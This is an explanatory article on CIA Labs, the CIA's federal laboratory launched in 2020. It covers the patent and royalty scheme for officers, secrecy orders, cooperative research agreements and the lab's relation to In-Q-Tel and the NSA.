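# CIA Labs: the CIA's federal laboratory and its patent royalties for officers

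## Why the CIA set up its own federal laboratory

CIA Labs is an in-house research arm of the US Central Intelligence Agency and the first part of the agency to have the legal status of a federal laboratory. The CIA (2020) launched it on 21 September 2020 with a notice, *CIA Unveils Its First Ever Federal Lab*. The new status allowed officers to patent inventions they made at work and share in the income. It also gave universities, companies and other government laboratories a standard way to do research with the agency.

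CIA scientists had been doing research for decades before CIA Labs launched, the agency's spokesperson, Nicole de Haay, said in Nextgov's *CIA’s New Innovation Lab Could Mean Big Paydays for Federal Scientists* (2020). She said the new legal form gave officers "unprecedented opportunities" to obtain patents and licences. Patrick Howell O'Neill reported in MIT Technology Review's *CIA’s new tech recruiting pitch* that officers could now file patents publicly for the first time. De Haay called the lab "a virtual lab", which the CIA manages from its headquarters while the officers involved work at different sites.

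### What a federal laboratory is

The CIA tied the lab to its Directorate of Science and Technology (DS&T), which develops technical means of collecting intelligence. CIA's *Directorate of Science and Technology* lists engineers, software specialists, chemists and costume designers among the directorate's staff, and describes their products as one-of-a-kind equipment for national security.

"Federal laboratory" is a broad legal category. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for technology policy, the term covers any laboratory that a federal agency owns, leases or otherwise uses and that the federal government funds, whether government staff or a contractor runs it. Before a 1986 amendment, the government had to own the laboratory as well as fund it. The broader definition suits CIA Labs, which has no research building of its own.

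Being a federal laboratory brings certain powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* section, an agency may let the director of its laboratory sign such an agreement, known as a CRADA, in which the laboratory and an outside partner share work and settle who owns the results.

Federal laboratory status also brings membership of the Federal Laboratory Consortium (FLC), which the CIA joined in 2020. The consortium links more than 300 federal laboratories and helps them with technology transfer, which means passing publicly funded inventions to companies, universities or other agencies, usually by licence. Congress chartered it in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, according to the consortium's *About FLC*. Policymakers of the time expected commercial use of federal technology to create jobs and new domestic markets, according to its *Our History*.

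A patent is a property right in an invention. It lasts 20 years from the filing date, according to the US government's guide *What is a Patent?*, and it lets the owner stop others from making, using or selling the invention in the United States. In exchange, the public gets to read how the invention works, which is the difficult part for an intelligence agency. The owner can also give someone else permission to use the invention, called a licence, in return for payments called royalties. LoTempio Law's *What is a patent?* (2011) compares this to renting out real estate.

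### The proposal of 2018

In the early 1960s Herbert Scoville, who led the CIA's short-lived Directorate of Research, proposed a laboratory inside the agency for exploring and testing new technologies. He also wanted primary responsibility for all of the agency's science and technology. The existing directorates pushed back, and Scoville soon stepped down, according to CIA's *Where Anything Is Possible* (2024). The agency's director, John McCone, then founded the Directorate of Science and Technology (DS&T) in 1963. Scoville's plan is a precedent for an in-house laboratory but not for the patent scheme, because Congress did not legally define a federal laboratory until 1980.

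CIA Labs dates back to 2018. Its deputy director, John Lewis, told The Washington Times (2022) that Dawn Meyerriecks, then head of the DS&T, had asked a couple of officers to devise a mechanism for future innovation in technology, and that their plan became CIA Labs. Washingtonian magazine credited the concept to Meyerriecks, who had earlier worked at AOL and the Defense Department. The two accounts are compatible if Meyerriecks set the problem and the officers worked out the answer. Neither outlet named the officers.

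In a 2021 interview with Federal News Network, Lewis described himself as a senior scientist who had supported the small team behind the plan. He said it took about two and a half years from the plan's inception to the signing of an authorization memo in September 2020, which suggests it began in spring 2018. That matches what he told The Washington Times a year later, though both dates come from him.

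### Competing with Silicon Valley for staff

Most of the press coverage in 2020 was about recruitment. O'Neill wrote that a spy agency cannot match Silicon Valley's salaries, reputations or patents, and presented CIA Labs as the agency's answer. Axios' *CIA launches new high-tech lab* also attributed the lab partly to worry about losing talent to private firms. The obvious inducement was money. Officers could receive 15% of the income from their patents, up to $150,000 a year, and O'Neill estimated that this could double most agency salaries.

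Meyerriecks had made the same case the week before the launch, at a summit of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance. According to Nextgov, she said licence revenue would reward inventors "over and above salary", which she called "a different way to think about taking care of our people". The agency soon used the offer in its recruiting. *Ask Molly* (2021), an instalment of a question-and-answer column on the CIA's website, listed the lab among the attractions for an engineering graduate and mentioned earnings beyond a government salary.

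Meyerriecks's best example was a man the DS&T wanted to hire, whom she called "one of the best battery folks in the country". He held more than 60 patents and would have had to give them up to join the agency. She told the story in late 2020 on the podcast Iron Butterfly, in the episode *Dawn Meyerriecks*, and Code and Dagger reported it in *The CIA, 'Secret Patents' and America's Best 'Battery Folks'*. The CIA could offer inventors only what Meyerriecks called secret patents. She seems to have meant applications under a secrecy order, a government order that keeps an application unpublished and blocks the grant of the patent while it lasts. "I almost think they're not real patents," she said, because nobody publishes them and nobody can license them.

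Someone who relied on patents for standing and part of their income would have lost some of both by joining the CIA, and a higher salary would have made up only for the lost income. It is less clear how far the federal laboratory solves the problem for the man in the anecdote. The new status concerns inventions that officers make while they work at the agency, but his difficulty, according to Code and Dagger, was with patents he already held. The outlet did not report whether he took the job.

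Lewis worried more about what happened to experts after the CIA hired them. He told Federal News Network that the agency recruits officers for their expertise and then puts them "in a bit of a vacuum". A chemist or computer scientist who cannot work with outside peers falls behind the field. By this reasoning, contact with outside research helps the CIA keep good people, even if they never earn a royalty.

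The government's existing schemes also left a gap. The intelligence agencies could already turn to In-Q-Tel, the independent non-profit investor that the CIA helped found in 1999, and to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which pays for basic and expensive research that companies and universities often leave undone. C4ISRNET's *CIA launches first federal lab* reports that neither was there to reward inventors on the CIA's own staff.

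This account is plausible, but it comes almost entirely from what officials have said. O'Neill, Nextgov and The Washington Times gave no figures for how many technical officers had left the agency or how many candidates had turned it down over patents, so the size of the problem CIA Labs was meant to fix is unknown.

### Joining the American research community

Lewis told The Washington Times that "the biggest realization" behind the lab, ahead of concerns about pay, was that the CIA's people were "not active participants in the U.S. research ecosystem". They kept going back to the same contractors, who in many fields were not the best source of new ideas, and because the agency had no ties to universities, it was missing the discovery stage of research entirely. The CIA worked with individual academics, but each relationship lasted only for a single project. It wanted something that would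 last longer than a grant to a professor or a contract with a firm.

The DS&T already worked with universities and national laboratories, but in the Federal News Network interview Lewis gave a practical reason for setting up a federal laboratory. American researchers know what a federal laboratory is and how to deal with one, while the CIA's own organisation complicates such dealings. Through the consortium, the agency's scientists can also find out what other laboratories are doing, and join that work or avoid repeating it.

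He said the CIA is "a tactical agency" and that training and research are typically the first things to suffer when it comes under pressure. The lab was partly an attempt to give research a more durable structure and to win support for it in Congress.

According to Code and Dagger, Meyerriecks complained that the agency could not quickly bring in outside experts, even for short periods, when an urgent technical question came up. The launch notice promised internships and externships as well as research partnerships, but gave no details of either.

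### Returning value to taxpayers

The CIA's *Ask Molly* (October 2020) made the economic argument that if taxpayers fund research, the agency should try, as far as possible, to see that the resulting technology pays dividends to the economy. The wording follows that of the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *About the FLC*, which described breakthroughs from public investment that "return dividends to our economy". To that extent, the CIA was adopting the standard case for technology transfer along with federal laboratory status.

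Meyerriecks told the September summit that the agency held intellectual property in batteries, navigation, artificial intelligence and other fields. C4ISRNET quoted her calling it a list that "we collectively own, but the world desperately needs". In 2020 both she and the agency's website cited the lithium-ion battery, now used in phones, as a precedent, saying the CIA had helped to develop it. The agency's own history of the DS&T, published in 2024, instead names the lithium-iodine battery, a different device best known for its use in heart pacemakers. If the later account is right, the precedent is more modest than the 2020 publicity suggested.

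The CIA also stood to make money, because it keeps any licence income that the inventor does not receive. Meyerriecks told MIT Technology Review that in the best case the agency's research and development could pay for itself. Lewis hoped taxpayers would benefit, and wanted officers to profit from their breakthroughs instead of watching private companies do so. These hopes can conflict, because the licence that earns the agency the most is not always the one that spreads an invention most widely.

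### Keeping a lead over rivals

In the launch notice, Meyerriecks said that the lab would "help us maintain our competitive edge and protect our nation". She told O'Neill more bluntly, "This is helping maintain US dominance". She named no rival in either remark. Eighteen months later, The Washington Times described CIA Labs as a response to Russian and Chinese schemes for enlisting scientists at American universities. The newspaper reported that Lewis listed stolen intellectual property among the reasons for the lab, but he mentioned neither country in the remarks it quoted. The emphasis on China came mainly from other material in the article, including testimony that the CIA's director, William Burns, gave to the Senate Intelligence Committee on the day the article appeared. Burns called technology the "main arena" of competition with China.

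This aim is in tension with the promise to share. In the same conversation with O'Neill, Meyerriecks said that the lab "democratizes the technology by making it available to the planet". A US patent stops competitors from using an invention in the United States, but anyone abroad can read it, and the owner has no rights in countries where it has not also obtained a patent. The two goals are compatible only if the CIA patents what it can safely reveal and keeps the rest secret. In *CIA launches federal lab, invites input from prospective partners* (2020), the Federal Laboratory Consortium welcomed the lab as a new member but warned that it was unclear how much of the lab's work would be public.

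### Artificial intelligence and the flood of sensor data

Artificial intelligence was one of the lab's research areas from the start. The CIA (2020) listed eight areas on the lab's first web page, and "artificial intelligence, machine learning, and data analytics" came second, after advanced materials and manufacturing. The others included biotechnology, blockchain, quantum computing and robotics. By August 2026 the CIA had added a ninth, energy and power sources.

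The order in which the CIA lists technologies is weak evidence of its priorities. The launch notice put artificial intelligence first, as does *Technology Collaboration*, the CIA's current guide for prospective partners. But in May 2021 the lab's director, Dan Wang, listed energy and biotechnology before it when he told an industry audience what the CIA was looking for, according to AFCEA's *The Intelligence Community Is Open for R&D Business* (2021).

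Meyerriecks told O'Neill that the CIA's sensors collect more data every second than the agency can handle. Sensors usually send their data back to a central system, where computers and analysts look for the small part that matters. That takes time and ties up a communications link with material nobody will ever use. Officers wanted a sensor that sorts its data on the spot and sends back only what is useful.

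The obstacle is hardware as much as software. Sorting images or signals takes a lot of computation, which uses electricity and gives off heat, but a sensor in the field has to be small and run on little power. Better batteries, better chips and more efficient programs would all help, which is one reason the battery specialist's work is relevant to the data problem. Meyerriecks gave the sensor as an example of an immediate need, but O'Neill did not report that CIA Labs had begun a project to build one.

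## How an officer's invention becomes a patent and a payment

Suppose a CIA officer designs a low-power circuit that lets a field sensor sort its own images. The government would normally own the design. Executive Order 10096, which President Truman signed in 1950, gives the government all rights to an employee's invention if it was made during working hours, or with government equipment, money or information, or as a direct result of official duties. The employee can keep title (legal ownership) only if the government contributed too little to justify taking it.

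### Disclosure and the decision to file

An officer first tells the agency about the invention. *Employee Inventions*, an internal CIA regulation, sets out how the agency determines who holds the rights, using the criteria in the executive order and the government-wide patent rules. It defines inventions broadly, including machines, designs, materials and improvements to them, and refers staff to the Office of General Counsel because many new ideas may be patentable. The regulation applies to any government employee performing agency functions, so it would cover an engineer on loan from another department but not a contractor's engineer.

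The agency next decides whether to apply for a patent. Since 2013, American patents have gone to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent, so if the agency takes a year to decide, a company working on a similar circuit could file first.

The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980 governs the rest of the process. Congress amended it in 1986 to give federal inventors a share of licence income, and the current rule is in the U.S. Code's *Distribution of royalties received by Federal agencies* (2024). Under the next provision in the Code, an agency that does not intend to file for a patent on an invention or otherwise promote it commercially must let the employee take title. The government keeps a free licence to use the invention, and the agency may require the employee to file promptly.

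An officer who filed for a patent alone would own it and could keep all the income. Filing alone would be little help with a secret invention, however, because the officer would face the same security check as any other applicant.

### The secrecy check

*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that a patent application must describe an invention in enough detail for someone with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it. The CIA therefore has to decide before filing whether it can safely publish the circuit. It could perhaps describe a general-purpose chip and leave out the sensor. If the design revealed what the agency's sensors can detect, the agency would have to keep it secret, so there would be no patent or royalty.

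Patent Office staff then screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send any that match to the relevant government agency. The current list is classified. A 1971 version that the Federation of American Scientists obtained includes chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable rafts, according to Nestor.

If the head of an interested agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes the procedure. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it annually for as long as it considers secrecy necessary. Examiners continue to assess the application but stop when they would otherwise approve a patent. The applicant can ask the Patent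 Office to lift the order, but a defence agency decides the request.

Some secrecy orders are stricter than others. The mildest lets the applicant keep using the technical data and file in certain foreign countries, as long as no disclosure violates export law. Another puts the application under the normal rules for classified material. Agencies outside the Defense Department, such as the CIA, use a general order. An applicant who violates an order risks a fine, prison and the loss of the application.

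At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a more recent total of 6,543.

Most secrecy orders apply to government inventors and contractors. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. The CIA is not listed as a sponsor in any year from 2020 to 2024. It may seldom send its secret inventions to the Patent Office, or another agency may request orders on its behalf.

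An inventor under a secrecy order has only a patent application, so Meyerriecks's remark that secret patents are hardly real is almost literally true. According to Code and Dagger, she said such a patent "goes into the same place the Ark of the Covenant does."

Some secrecy orders last for decades, and by the time they end, the technology may have lost its market. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Patent Office had no record of a patent on any of the inventions it released from secrecy in 2018.

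Secrecy also affects who gets paid. Royalties depend on an invention's commercial value, which may have little to do with its value to intelligence. An officer whose circuit is used in mobile phones could earn a large sum, while a colleague whose better circuit stays secret earns nothing from licensing. The law partly addresses this by allowing a laboratory to use its own share of royalties to reward other technical staff, including those who develop classified technology with no commercial use. These rewards are possible only when other people's inventions have brought in royalties.

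### Ownership and licensing

If the circuit passes the secrecy check, the officer assigns the rights to the United States and the application goes ahead. An examiner can still reject it, for instance because someone else has already published the idea. If the Patent Office grants the patent, it lists the officer as the inventor, but the government owns the patent.

The agency, as owner, decides whether to license the circuit, to whom and on what terms. Press accounts blurred this point. MIT Technology Review reported that officers could "patent, license, and profit from their work", and Axios that they could patent their own inventions. The CIA has an office that handles technology transfer for all its laboratories, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Central Intelligence Agency*. A company can license an existing patent or acquire rights through a CRADA. The patent earns money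 only if a company pays for rights to the circuit.

### The inventor's share

Licence income goes to the laboratory that produced the invention. Each year it must pay the inventor the first $2,000 and then at least 15% of the rest, not counting any money the licensee pays towards patent costs. The payment comes on top of salary and does not affect the officer's pension. Nobody may receive more than $150,000 a year unless the President approves a larger award.

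The cap was originally $100,000. Congress raised it to $150,000 in 1996 and did not change it when it last amended the rule, in 2000. The cap was still $150,000 in April 2026, according to the text of the law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Distribution of Royalties Received by Federal Agencies* (2026). Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so the cap is worth about half what it was then.

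After the first $2,000 in royalties, the law requires an agency to pay the inventor at least 15%. MIT Technology Review and Axios reported the share as 15%. Katie Malone of the trade outlet MeriTalk wrote "up to 15 percent", and Code and Dagger attributed the same phrase to Meyerriecks, but that wording wrongly presents the minimum as a maximum. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gives its inventors 25%, a spokesperson told the Daily Dot. None of the reports on CIA Labs mentioned a rate above 15%.

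At the minimum rate, a sole inventor whose circuit earns $100,000 a year in licence income receives $2,000 plus 15% of the remaining $98,000, or $16,700. The inventor reaches the cap when yearly licence income is about $988,667, slightly less than the $1 million needed at a flat 15%.

Two inventors share one payment. The law does not fix the split, but if they divide the $16,700 equally, each receives $8,350. Because the cap applies to each person, together they could receive up to $300,000, which would require almost $2 million in licence income.

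| Yearly licence income | Sole inventor receives | Each of two equal inventors receives | Laboratory keeps, with a sole inventor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $3,200 | $1,600 | $6,800 |
| $100,000 | $16,700 | $8,350 | $83,300 |
| $988,667 | $150,000 | $75,000 | $838,667 |
| $2,000,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $1,850,000 |

The $2,000 rule makes the scheme generous to inventors whose patents earn little. An inventor whose patent brings in $10,000 a year gets almost a third of it.

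### Comparison with CIA salaries

MIT Technology Review's estimate that the scheme could double most agency salaries is correct only for officers whose royalties are at or near the $150,000 cap. CIA's *Innovation and Tech* advertises four jobs with starting salaries between $70,685 and $128,956, all below the cap. These jobs are all in intelligence operations, so they are only a rough guide to what engineers earn, and experienced recruits can start higher.

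Few patents are likely to earn that much. An invention would have to bring in about $460,000 a year for the officer's share to match the lowest advertised salary, and about $848,000 to match the highest. The $16,700 from a $100,000 licence would add 24% to the lowest salary and 13% to the highest, which is a good bonus but would not close the pay gap with a large technology company.

A recruit would also have to discount the royalties heavily. Unlike a private firm's salary, they depend on the agency agreeing to file, the invention passing the secrecy check, the examiner allowing the patent and a company wanting the product, and even a successful invention could take years to pay anything.

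The scheme is even weaker as a way of keeping staff, because by law inventors keep receiving payments after they leave the agency. An officer with a profitable patent could take a job in Silicon Valley and still collect the royalty. However, the prospect of future inventions might persuade someone to stay.

Outsiders cannot easily check what federal inventors receive. A bill that would require federal workers to disclose their royalties reached the Senate's calendar in September 2025, according to ModernAction's *Royalty Transparency Act*.

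### Could the research pay for itself?

When Meyerriecks hoped that research could pay for itself, she apparently meant research by her directorate's research office, whose budget she called "small", according to Code and Dagger. The hope is less far-fetched for that office than for all the CIA's technical work, but she gave no figure.

An invention with one inventor that earns just enough in a year to reach the cap leaves the laboratory about $839,000. If the office had a budget of $10 million a year, it would need twelve such inventions, each earning that much every year, to cover it. The office would also have to pay for filing and managing the patents.

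The law would allow this, because a laboratory may spend its share of the royalties on research, as well as on staff rewards, training, scientific exchange and managing its patents. Any money left unspent at the end of the second fiscal year after it arrives goes to the Treasury. If an agency's royalties, after it pays the inventors, exceed 5% of its budget, it must also give the Treasury 75% of the excess. That threshold is based on the whole CIA's budget, so a small research office could probably fund itself without reaching it.

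Finding enough buyers is harder. The directorate makes much of its equipment for a single purpose, and secrecy keeps some of its inventions off the market. One very successful product, such as a new kind of battery, could bring in a lot of money, but an agency cannot plan its research budget around that possibility. The NSA's licensing programme can't be used for comparison, because NSA officials declined to tell the Daily Dot how much money it brings in.

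### Was the CIA filing public patents for the first time?

MIT Technology Review's "first time" claim, which Malone repeated, is plausible, but the available records do not settle it.

The CIA was dealing with patents long before 2020. In *Nomination of DDS&T Representatives to the CIA Patent Board*, R. E. Hineman (1983), then head of the Directorate of Science and Technology, nominated a new chairman for the board to replace one who was about to retire. In the CIA's *Patent Board Records*, the departing chairman wrote to the agency's head of administration about the board's files. Neither memo mentions a public patent. The board may have dealt only with secret applications and questions about who owned an invention.

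The officers' right to a share of the income also seems to be older than CIA Labs. When an employee who does not work in a laboratory assigns an invention to an agency, the U.S. Code treats the unit involved as a laboratory for royalty payments. Under that rule, if the CIA had patented and licensed an officer's invention in 2005, the officer would have been entitled to the same minimum share. If so, the agency's willingness to publish and license inventions changed more in 2020 than the officers' legal rights did.

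The NSA had already been doing this for 30 years. It launched its Technology Transfer Program in 1990, under the same 1986 law that the CIA later used. The program offers companies and universities patent licences and joint research agreements. IPqwery's patent listing *The United States of America as represented by the Director, National Security Agency* has 58 records under that name, 57 of them from before 2020.

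The NSA also had to separate what it could publish from what it had to keep secret, and it found a fair amount to publish. NSA (2017) announced an updated catalogue of patents available for licence, including digital camera fingerprinting and a simpler way of synchronising communication devices. According to the Daily Dot, NSA staff at a trade show for defence laboratories displayed a small, flexible circuit they had developed to sew into Air Force pilots' uniforms, so that a pilot who came down far from any phone tower could send a location signal.

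## Who runs the lab, and how it works with the directorates, universities and In-Q-Tel

CIA Labs has had three publicly named leaders. In November 2020 Washingtonian reported that Meyerriecks ran it from her office at Langley, the CIA's headquarters. AFCEA reported that Dan Wang, speaking as the lab's director at an intelligence symposium on 26 May 2021, compared it to "a baby with a mustache" and said he expected it to grow fast. John Lewis was deputy director when The Washington Times interviewed him in March 2022.

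Wang may have taken over from Meyerriecks, or he may have run the lab day to day while she oversaw it as head of the DS&T. She had left that post by the time of Lewis's interview.

Lewis is the only one of the three whose dates are clear. His CV lists him as deputy director and chief technical officer from 2020 to 2023. He had spent most of his career building radio and tracking equipment for the CIA and had also served overseas. At the lab he set research priorities, looked for partners and helped start the agency's programme for managing intellectual property.

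The CIA does not appear to have named a successor to either Wang or Lewis, and its web page for the lab lists no staff. Any successors may be listed under the lab's other names, "CIA Federal Labs", which Wang used, and "CIA Research Labs", which appears in Lewis's CV.

### The lab and the directorates

The lab studies artificial intelligence and data analytics, but it is tied to the DS&T rather than to the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI), which handled data, computing and cyber work until 2026. In early 2021 the CIA described the DDI as the newest of its five directorates, staffed by software developers and data engineers, and listed CIA Labs separately.

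The most likely explanation is that the lab and the DDI did different kinds of work. DDI officers built and deployed digital tools. Lewis told Federal News Network that the lab does early and middle-stage research, and that "we are not here developing capabilities for the CIA". It works on technologies that later equipment will need. If so, research into a chip that can run image-recognition software on very little power would suit the lab, while a program that helps analysts search the resulting images would suit the DDI.

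In 2020 and 2021 Lewis held a second job as deputy chief of a department in the DS&T's new Office of Research, Engagement and Data Exploitation. The department dealt with universities, national laboratories and companies, much as CIA Labs did, and Lewis had to align its work with that of CIA Labs. The overlap suggests that CIA Labs began more as a new legal route for research the directorate was already arranging than as a separate organisation.

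Lewis said the lab had only "a small internal structure" and relied on experts elsewhere in the agency. He told The Washington Times that officers came from across the CIA and from other intelligence agencies, but would not say how many. He chose research topics with the CIA's operational units and those other agencies.

Officers could also bring ideas to the lab. Washingtonian reported that Meyerriecks's team helped them apply for patents and put them in touch with experts. So a DDI data scientist could presumably take part without moving to the DS&T. Neither Lewis nor Meyerriecks explained who pays for an officer's time on a lab project, or what happens if the officer's manager objects.

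By 2024, the CIA had also added its first chief technology officer and a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, which were to work with both directorates, according to its *Technology at the Agency*.

### How outsiders take part

An outside researcher can propose a partnership, suggest a consortium project or apply for a CRADA. A consortium project brings several organisations together on one problem. Nextgov reported that the lab joined the Federal Consortium for Advanced Batteries in 2020, which works on developing and producing lithium batteries.

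For a partnership or a consortium project, the CIA asks people to send their ideas through its contact form. A CRADA applicant must also provide:

- the organisation's name and physical address
- the principal investigator's name, email address, and office and mobile numbers
- one or two paragraphs on the proposed research, including the tasks and the possible benefits to each side

This is more an introduction than a research proposal. At this stage, the CIA does not ask for a budget, a timetable or a list of the applicant's existing patents. On its general page for technology companies, the CIA promises a reply within 45 days, but only if it is interested.

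Under the U.S. Code's section on CRADAs, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but it cannot give money to a partner outside the federal government. The partner can contribute all of these and money as well. A professor who needs the CIA to pay for a doctoral student would therefore need a grant or a contract. The CIA says the lab "sponsors" consortium projects, so the lab presumably uses other agreements to pay for research.

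Ownership of an invention depends on whose employee made it. If the partner's employee made it alone, the partner can keep title, and the government normally receives a free licence to use it for its own purposes. If a CIA officer made it or helped to make it, the partner can take an exclusive licence in a field that the two sides agree on in advance, and the government keeps the right to use the invention for free.

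Suppose a CIA officer invents a longer-lasting battery while working with a medical company under a CRADA. The company could take exclusive rights to use it in heart implants. The CIA could still use the battery in its own sensors and license it to a carmaker. The officer would receive the usual inventor's share of any royalties.

The law also protects a partner's trade secrets and lets the laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years. These protections matter to a company deciding whether to show the CIA unpatented work. In May 2021, eight months after the launch, the lab was still setting up its intellectual property protections, according to AFCEA. Lewis declined to identify any partners in 2022, so it is unclear how many organisations, if any, had signed a CRADA by then.

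### Discovery at universities, development at the agency

Lewis wanted universities to work on discovery and on advancing a technology until it was ready for a development programme. He told The Washington Times that the work after that point was "not where we want academia". He said the CIA's interest in batteries is no secret, but it may keep secret what it later does with one.

Lewis told Federal News Network that a technology that reaches this point might pass to industry in general, to one of the CIA's established contractors or back into the agency. It might also fail. In the lab's first battery project, CIA experts revived university research that had stalled for lack of a sponsor, but Lewis acknowledged that the technology might prove impossible to manufacture.

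Dividing the work this way spares academics most of the burden of secrecy. The National Academies' *Leveraging Expertise from the Full U.S. S&T Ecosystem* argues that research often needs no classification until someone is ready to build it into an application or operation. Academics generally want to publish, and intelligence work usually requires a security clearance, which typically takes 18 months or more. The National Academies therefore recommended that the intelligence agencies do more unclassified research with outsiders.

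The same report supports Lewis's complaint about isolation. Its committee found that intelligence scientists usually "sit on the sidelines" at technical meetings, even government ones. At open conferences they often have to wear name tags that list their employer only as "U.S. Government", which tells other attendees that they work for an intelligence agency. The committee also found distrust on both sides. Some academics and company scientists avoid the agencies because they object to things the agencies have done, and simpler contracts will not change their minds.

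Under Lewis's approach, the people who understand a technology best may leave the project just as the CIA starts trying to make it work in the field. The agency can reduce this problem by having its own officers take part in the early research rather than only read the results. That is a practical reason to have officers work in the lab instead of just funding professors.

The NSA has gone further in sharing premises with universities. It runs a laboratory for analysis research on North Carolina State University's campus and two others in partnership with the University of Maryland, and all three can do classified work, according to the National Academies. The CIA chose not to build its own sites. Lewis said that government research sites tend to outlive their purpose, leaving officials to decide what to do with them. Using its partners' facilities lets the CIA start and close projects quickly.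 However, ordinary university laboratories cannot do classified work, so a virtual lab makes the handover from academia to the agency harder to avoid.

### The lab's web page in 2020 and 2026

In December 2020 the CIA said on the lab's web page that it sought collaboration with "other federal labs and academia". By August 2026 it had added industry and state and local governments to the list.

Little has changed for companies. The 2020 page already explained how to apply for a CRADA, and the instructions have hardly changed since. In October 2020, the CIA told private firms to apply that way. The invitation to state and local governments is new, but the CIA gives no example of a project with one.

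The CIA added energy research to its list, but this only brought the page up to date, since the lab's battery work dates from 2020. A more important addition is that, according to the 2026 page, CIA Labs manages the CIA's technology transfer programmes as part of its legal responsibilities as a federal laboratory. The 2020 page described the lab only as a place for research and partnerships. Managing these programmes gives the lab a role in inventions from the whole agency, including ones that did not begin as lab projects.

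Neither version of the page mentions that officers can patent their inventions and earn royalties, although this was the main attraction in the launch publicity. The omission is weak evidence that the CIA has lost interest in the scheme, because the page is for outside partners and the 2020 version left it out when the scheme was new. The CIA did shift its emphasis in describing the lab's benefits, from officers' access to leading researchers and "stimulating national security challenges" in 2020 to solutions for the CIA's mission by 2026.

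### In-Q-Tel and the example of Keyhole

CIA Labs and In-Q-Tel both came out of the DS&T. Ruth David, who headed the directorate in the 1990s, had the idea for In-Q-Tel, and a small team of CIA staff spent the second half of 1998 testing it on investors and executives in Silicon Valley. Rick Yannuzzi, a member of the start-up team, wrote in the CIA's *In-Q-Tel* (2000) that the agency had concluded it could not compete with commercial firms for information technology or for the people who made it. Twenty years later, the CIA set up its own lab partly to compete for those people.

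In-Q-Tel invests in companies whose staff do the inventing. Under the founding agreement, In-Q-Tel and its partner companies keep title to what they create and decide how to divide the income. The government receives a permanent, paid-up licence to use the invention for its own purposes, much like the licence it gets under a CRADA. The licence does not include finished products, so a CIA unit that wants one has to arrange a separate contract.

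In-Q-Tel's money comes mostly from taxpayers. It received about $495.3 million in public funds over the five years to 2018, according to The Washington Times (2021), or roughly $99 million a year. CIA Labs has no published budget. In-Q-Tel, which now calls itself IQT, usually puts between $500,000 and $3 million into an agreement to develop a technology, and takes a small share in the company and an observer's seat on its board. It often invests alongside private venture capital firms, so the government pays only part of the cost.

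| | Officer's invention at the CIA | CRADA with CIA Labs | In-Q-Tel investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invents | CIA officers | The partner's staff, CIA officers or both | The company's staff |
| Who owns the result | Usually the government | Usually the inventor's employer | Usually the company |
| Who pays | The CIA | Both sides, but the CIA cannot pay the partner | Taxpayers, often with private investors |
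| What the CIA receives | Ownership and most of any licence income | Free use, and licence income from its officers' inventions | A licence for government use and a chance to buy the product |

Keyhole, the best-known example, was a small company whose software let users fly over a three-dimensional globe made from satellite and aerial images. In-Q-Tel backed it, Google bought it in 2004, and its technology became the core of Google Earth, as Praxis' *Spy Agency Goes to Market* recounts. The CIA gained a tool for viewing maps and imagery, while the company's owners kept the software and could sell it to Google.

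If a CIA officer had written Keyhole's software at work and the agency had patented it, Google would have needed a licence from the government. A licence might not have led to Google Earth, because it would only have given Google permission to use the invention, whereas Keyhole had a working business and staff who could move to Google with the code.

The CIA has sometimes blurred this difference. Its February 2021 recruiting column cited both the technology behind Google Earth and a battery developed by the CIA's own researchers as evidence that the federal government innovates. The Google Earth technology came from Keyhole, whose success shows that the CIA can pick and support a useful company, but a prospective engineer can learn little from it about inventing things as an officer.

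Secrecy also limits what some In-Q-Tel companies can say about their customers. Yannuzzi wrote that In-Q-Tel would avoid work that the government would later classify, because that would put off business partners. But the maker of the Molar Mic, a communication device worn on the back teeth, told Fortune (2025) that it would not exist without In-Q-Tel's 2009 investment but could not say who was buying it.

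By 2021 In-Q-Tel had also started IQT Emerge, a programme for inventors inside government. This brought its work closer to the lab's, since a government scientist might now go to In-Q-Tel for help turning an idea into a business. The lab could handle the patent while In-Q-Tel helped find a company to use it, but neither has announced such an arrangement.

### The changes of 2026

The CIA's biggest technology announcements of 2026 were about buying from companies. On 9 February the CIA (2026) introduced a new acquisition framework, with central vetting of suppliers and faster approval of information technology. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, explained why in a June speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). Buying a new technology for agency-wide use had taken up to 24 months, and a security assessment then took at least nine more. Ratcliffe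 wanted most purchases to take less than six months, and said the CIA had made nearly 400 in the previous half-year.

Ratcliffe also announced an Office of Corporate Partnerships, to give companies a single point of contact, and said the DDI was becoming the Directorate of Mission Systems. The new directorate concentrates on cybersecurity, data and computing infrastructure, and no longer handles offensive cyber operations or intelligence from public sources. That makes it sound less like the "engine of creativity" the CIA called the DDI in 2021. Ratcliffe did not say whether any of the DDI's more inventive work would move to the DS&T.

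Neither the February release nor the June speech mentions CIA Labs. This could mean the lab matters less to the current leadership, but both announcements were about products that companies already sell, while the lab works on technology that is not yet ready to buy. The reorganisation, as far as Ratcliffe described it, also left the lab's parent directorate unchanged.

In September 2026, the CIA's page on technology collaboration still listed CIA Labs first among the agency's internal resources, ahead of the procurement office and Digital Gateway, which deals with technology suppliers. It listed In-Q-Tel separately as an affiliated partner. Three months after Ratcliffe's speech, the page still gave companies several points of contact and did not mention the Office of Corporate Partnerships.

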